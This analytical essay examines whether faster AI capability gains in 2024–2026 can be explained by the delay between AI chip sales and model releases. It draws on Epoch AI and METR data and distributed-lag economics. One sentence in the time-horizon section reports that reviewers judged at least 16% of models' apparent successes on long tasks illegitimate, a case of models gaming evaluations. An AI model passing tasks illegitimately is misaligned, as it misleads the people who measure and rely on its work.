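xAI paid for Colossus 1 and trained Grok 3 there. Since May 2026 Anthropic has rented the whole site. The money that built it in 2024 therefore helped produce a Grok model about five months after the site opened, and could help produce a Claude model two years later. Neither delay is wrong, but capex figures alone can't tell anyone which model to compare with the spending.

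Because of the rental, the same chips also appear in two sets of accounts. They are capex in xAI's accounts for 2024 and part of the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in 2026 for Colossus 1 and a portion of Colossus 2. Adding xAI's capex to Anthropic's compute bill would count the hardware twice. In May 2026, about 300,000 H100-equivalents would move from one lab to another in a list of chip users, but not in a list of chip owners.

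Google rents chips from SpaceX and rents out its own to Anthropic, which has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. Some of Google's capex therefore pays for computing that Claude uses, and some of the computing behind Gemini may soon come from a data center that Google didn't build.

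## Whether capability outran compute once the dates are matched

In 2023, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold. GPT-4 came out that March, and no other model released that year beat it on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2024, growth in the computing power sold slowed to about 2.5×, yet the best score on the index rose by 16 points, more than twice as much as in 2023. When the dates are matched, the best models seem to have improved faster just as the supply of new chips began to grow more slowly.

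GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so none of the chips sold in 2023 could have helped to train it. Many of the chips sold late in 2023 went into use only in 2024. Matching chips with the models they could have trained therefore explains part of why capability seemed to outrun compute.

### How fast models improved

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025. Epoch AI kept the 17 that set a record and fitted their scores with two straight lines that meet at a single date. It tried 5,000 dates for the meeting point, and April 8, 2024 gave the smallest errors. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

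Both the size and the date of this speed-up are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from 1.3× to 3.1× for the size, and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines scored better than a single line in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the test penalized the extra complexity.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, by how well each curve predicts later scores. Progress sped up on three of the measures. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, described the data best, but several smoothly bending curves did nearly as well. The acceleration may therefore have been gradual, with no single date at which it began.

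The index has kept rising quickly since then. Epoch AI reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on November 9, 2026. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, fitted to scores up to June, gave about 168 for that date, with the upper end of the 90% interval at about 174.

Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up. The horizon used to double every seven months, or grow 3.3× a year. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's current fit for models since 2023 has it doubling every 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158), or growing about 7× a year.

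The time-horizon figures also have problems. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026. The models were the same, so the new tasks alone made progress look about 26% faster. METR had measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the models' apparent successes illegitimate. Several of the newest models also have no published horizon, so the trend is of limited use for late 2026.

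### Moving the chips of 2023

The chip figures come from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026), which doesn't include growth rates for 2021 or 2022. For those years the table uses a guess of 2.5× a year, the growth rate that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports for the leading AI clusters. Figures in parentheses depend on that guess.

The ECI column gives the rise in the record score during each year. The time-horizon column gives the rise in the longest horizon on METR's original tasks, which was 9 minutes at the end of 2023, 39 minutes at the end of 2024 and 289 minutes at the end of 2025. The remaining columns give the growth of chip sales behind each year's models, for different delays between a chip's sale and a model's release.

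| Models of | ECI gain | Time horizon | No delay | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | | 6× | (3.9×) | (2.5×) | (2.5×) | (2.5×) |
| 2024 | 16 | 4.6× | 2.5× | 3.9× | 6× | (3.9×) | (2.5×) |
| 2025 | 12 | 7.4× | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× | 3.9× | 6× |
| 2026, to November 9 | 19 | | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× |

A 12-month delay matches the sixfold growth of 2023 with the models of 2024, an 18-month delay splits it between the models of 2024 and 2025, and a 24-month delay matches it with those of 2025. The delays in earlier sections add up to 7 to 15 months from the sale of a chip to the release of a model, so the 12-month column is probably the most accurate.

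Index points have no unit in common with chips or dollars, so a 16-point gain can't be judged large or small against sixfold growth. But the points gained per doubling of chip sales can be compared from one year to the next, and nearly all of the apparent jump in 2024 came from comparing the wrong dates. With a 12-month delay between chip sales and the index, the gain per doubling was 5.4 points in 2023 and 6.4 in 2024. On the same dates, it was 2.8 and 12.5, a more than fourfold increase.

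The later improvement remains with the same 12-month delay. The ratio is 9.4 points per doubling for 2025 models and about 17 for 2026 models.

### How much of the speed-up is left

The record would have gained about 24 points between the start of 2024 and November 9, 2026 if it had kept its old pace of 8.3 points a year. It gained 48 points, and the question is how many of the extra 24 the surge in chip sales could explain.

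Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of compute. If the same is true of the ECI, a year of models built on the surge should gain almost twice as much as usual, or about 8 extra points, because the surge's sixfold growth is about 2.6 doublings and the usual 2.5× growth is about 1.3. With a delay of 12, 18 or 24 months, all 8 extra points fall after the start of 2024. With a delay of six months, 4 do, and with no delay, none do.

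Correcting the dates explains at most about a third of the extra gain, leaving 16 points unexplained. This estimate depends heavily on the old pace, for which Epoch AI's 90% interval is 6 to 11 points a year. If the old pace was 6 points, the surge explains about a fifth of the extra gain, and if it was 11, almost two thirds.

The calculation also uses the flow of new chips, while companies train models on the stock of chips already installed. If the flow grew at the rates in the table, the stock would have grown 3.6× in 2023, 3.5× in 2024, 2.8× in 2025 and 2.6× in 2026. The average for the first three years is 3.3×, the same as the single smooth trend that Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* fits to total capacity since 2022. The surge still adds about 8 points eventually, but over several years. It makes progress at most about 40% faster than before in any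 year, which is too little to explain the models of 2024.

The sixfold figure could be somewhat high. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023 and other chip designers only from 2024, so growth could look too fast in any year when a new company enters the total. Still, Nvidia's accounts alone show a surge. Epoch AI reports that the company's revenue from computing products rose from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after. Revenue therefore grew 3.4× and then 2.6×, though this measures dollars rather than computing power.

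A bigger doubt is whether world chip sales are the right input. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading clusters doubled every nine months, a steady trend with no surge to shift to another date. Its dataset covers only 10% to 20% of existing capacity, however, so it could have missed a surge. If frontier models depend more on the largest clusters than on the world's total, redating explains nothing about 2024. According to Epoch AI, the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that is a real change from nine months, models from 2025 onward should have improved nearly 30% faster, which would account for some of what remains unexplained.

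### How economists estimate a delay

So far every chip has had the same delay, which can't be right. Some of the chips behind a model may have been running for two years, while others arrived in the last month of training. Economists have a standard way to deal with this, called a distributed lag. Pollock, in *The Almon Lag*, writes it as

y(t) = β₀x(t) + β₁x(t−1) + … + βₖx(t−k) + ε(t).

Here y is the outcome, x is the input and ε is everything else. Each β is the weight of the input from that many periods ago. In 1965 the economist Shirley Almon used this approach to study how companies' spending on buildings and equipment follows their capital appropriations, the sums they have approved for such projects. This resembles the first step in AI, from a commitment to capex.

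A long lag has too many weights to estimate. If spending depends on approvals from the current quarter and the previous eight, it has nine weights. *Almon Lag* (Waud, 2018) explains that Almon assumed the weights lie on a smooth polynomial curve. A quadratic curve, for example, needs only three numbers, however many quarters it covers.

The surge of 2023 is much less sharp if the delays vary. One invented set of weights, applied to the logarithm of chip sales, puts 20% on inputs from 6 months before release, 40% on those from 12 months, 30% on 18 months and 10% on 24 months. The growth behind each year's models is then 2.7× in 2023, 4.4× in 2024, 3.1× in 2025 and 2.5× in 2026, so the surge appears as two years of moderately high growth instead of one extraordinary year.

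Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982) models an economy in which an investment project takes four quarters and absorbs a quarter of its cost in each, but adds nothing to production until it is finished. A weighted average of past spending would credit a half-built project with half its output. A half-built data center trains no models, so Kydland and Prescott's approach is better for a single site. For the whole industry, with hundreds of buildings opening at different times, the weighted average is a reasonable approximation.

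### Why only a bend can reveal the delay

Neither method can find the delay if everything grows smoothly. Suppose chip sales grow at a constant rate g, so that x(t) = x₀e^(gt), and that the index depends on the logarithm of chip sales L years earlier:

y(t) = a + b log x(t − L) = a + b log x₀ + bgt − bgL.

The delay L appears only in the last term, which doesn't change over time. Nobody knows a, the score that goes with a given amount of compute, so any L will fit if a is adjusted to match. A delay of six months and a delay of three years can give exactly the same line through the scores. More years of data won't show which delay is right as long as both series stay smooth.

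A change in the growth rate of chip sales can be used to estimate the lag. If sales start growing faster on some date, models should start improving faster L years later. Growth in chip sales jumped around January 2023 and the capability index started rising faster in April 2024, which gives a delay of 15 months. That is at the top of the 7 to 15 months estimated from known chip sales, data center openings and model releases.

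The dates are too uncertain for the agreement to be strong evidence. Epoch AI's interval for the date of the bend allows any delay from about 2 to 20 months. Epoch AI also fitted the same kind of model to METR's time horizons and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, which would make the delay 21 months. Annual growth rates are also too coarse to show which month the surge began.

The end of the surge in chip growth provides a second test. Chip growth fell back around January 2024, so a 15-month delay predicts that models would start improving more slowly around April 2025. Improvement did slow a little. The record score rose 19 points in the year up to April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, and then about 13 points a year until Fable 5 in June 2026. If the surge alone explained the faster improvement, the pace would have dropped to about 8 points a year. But Epoch AI thinks the first reasoning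 models brought a one-time jump in scores as well as a faster trend, and a one-time jump would also produce one unusually good year followed by slower ones.

The yearly figures are also sensitive to single release dates. If OpenAI had released o1 three weeks later than December 17, 2024, the table would show a gain of 10 points for 2024 and 18 for 2025, and a 24-month delay would appear to fit better than a 12-month one. The time horizons already point to the longer delay, since they grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, but METR's interval for its longest horizon of 2025 runs from under two hours to more than 20.

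Economists have the same trouble even with far more data. TIBCO's *Distributed Lags Analysis* explains that neighboring values of an input are often so similar that software can't separate their effects. Almon's curve reduces the problem, but *Lags, Distributed* notes that there is no real guidance on how long the lag should be or which polynomial to use. Pakes and Griliches show in *Estimating Distributed Lags in Short Panels* that estimating the weights from short records requires assumptions about the inputs from before the records begin. The guess of 2.5× for 2021 and 2022 is an assumption of this kind. If chip sales grew more slowly than that, the surge was an even sharper change and would explain more of the speed-up.

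The first analysis includes 17 record-setting models and the September update includes 23, but there has been only one clear surge in chip sales. That isn't enough data to estimate a spread of delays, or even to choose confidently between a one-year delay and a two-year one.

### What dating can't settle

Several other things changed at about the time the 2023 chips should have started to matter. Within a few months, companies began to use much more reinforcement learning, their models began to reason at length before answering, and customers began to pay for more computing per answer. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes, and a delayed surge in hardware is another possible explanation for what happened in that period.

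Comparing models by their own training compute is one way to see how much of the gain in capability came from something other than hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8e24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That is little more than a quarter of GPT-4's total, yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-4 scored 126. Grok 4 took about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored 147. Changing the assumed delay doesn't affect this comparison, because it uses the compute that trained each model. Moonshot may have needed less compute because it learned from other companies' models, but most of Kimi K2.5's 22-point lead over GPT-4 must still have come from something other than a bigger training run.

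The pattern of gains also favors better post-training as an explanation. The three measures that sped up all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reinforcement learning works best. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts at an unusual machine learning task with no outside tools. More hardware should have improved WeirdML scores too. However, WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

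What the ECI measures may also have changed. Benchmarks last only one to three years before the best models get nearly everything right, and Epoch AI builds the index by joining old benchmarks to new ones. *General capability* argues that the size of a point on such an index depends on modeling assumptions, and that people design benchmarks in response to what models can do. If benchmark designers turned to coding and mathematics because models had started improving there, the index could show a general speed-up when the improvement was concentrated in those subjects. Redating the chips can't correct this error, because it is in the measure of capability.

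The 19-point gain in 2026 is the hardest to explain with hardware. Chip sales had been growing at the same 2.5× rate for the previous two years, whichever delay is used. The leading labs' own compute grew faster than that, but OpenAI's was already growing about fourfold a year in 2024. AI systems may now be speeding up research. Globaia reports that METR, in a November 5 assessment, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Epoch AI also raises the possibility that AI is speeding up research, but cautions that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point, and 11 of the year's 19 points came after June.

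### What to expect from the models of 2027

With a delay of 7 to 15 months between chip sale and model release, most 2027 models will be developed on chips sold in 2026. Those sales seem to have grown at about the usual 2.5× a year. The large rise in capital spending fits that rate, since each dollar also buys about 30% more computing power than a year earlier. The record spending of 2026 is therefore a reason to expect progress to continue in 2027, but not to expect it to speed up. Much of what companies committed to in 2026 will also arrive too late for 2027's models.

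Google's chips could be an exception. Somala and You (2026) report in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of these chips doubled in one quarter of 2026. Those chips should affect released models during 2027, mainly Google's and Anthropic's. One quarter doesn't establish a trend, but if these two companies pulled ahead of OpenAI in the second half of 2027, a delay of about a year between chip shipment and model release would be a natural explanation.

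At 14 points a year, the trend for reasoning models would rise from about 170 at the start of 2027 to 184 at the end, but Fable 5.2 has already scored 174. A record of 184 in December 2027 would therefore be on trend, yet only 10 points higher after nearly 14 months, which is close to the pace before 2024. Anyone making a prediction for 2027 should say whether they are starting from the trend or from Fable 5.2's score.

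Some people expect progress to slow regardless of chip supply. In early 2025, labs including OpenAI and Anthropic said they could keep scaling up reinforcement learning at the current rate for only one or two years before running out of infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that time horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 for the same reason. If progress returns to its old pace in 2027 even though the chips due in 2026 arrive on schedule, the faster progress came mostly from labs moving compute into reinforcement learning, which they can do only once.

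The delay can be tested fairly only if chip growth changes again, and it may already have. Growth in chip sales may have slowed further since 2024, though the evidence isn't statistically significant, and Epoch AI thinks it might be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. If the lull was real and the delay is about a year, models should improve a little more slowly around the middle of 2027, then faster as Rubin systems come into use. If model improvement instead slowed at the same time as chip sales, that would be evidence against a delay of about a year. So would a sharp acceleration in model improvement in early 2027 without a rise in chip growth a year earlier.

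Even a large change would take months to notice. A record must be about 4 points below the trend to fall outside Epoch AI's 90% interval. If the pace halved on January 1, 2027, from 14 points a year to 7, the gap wouldn't reach 4 points until late July.
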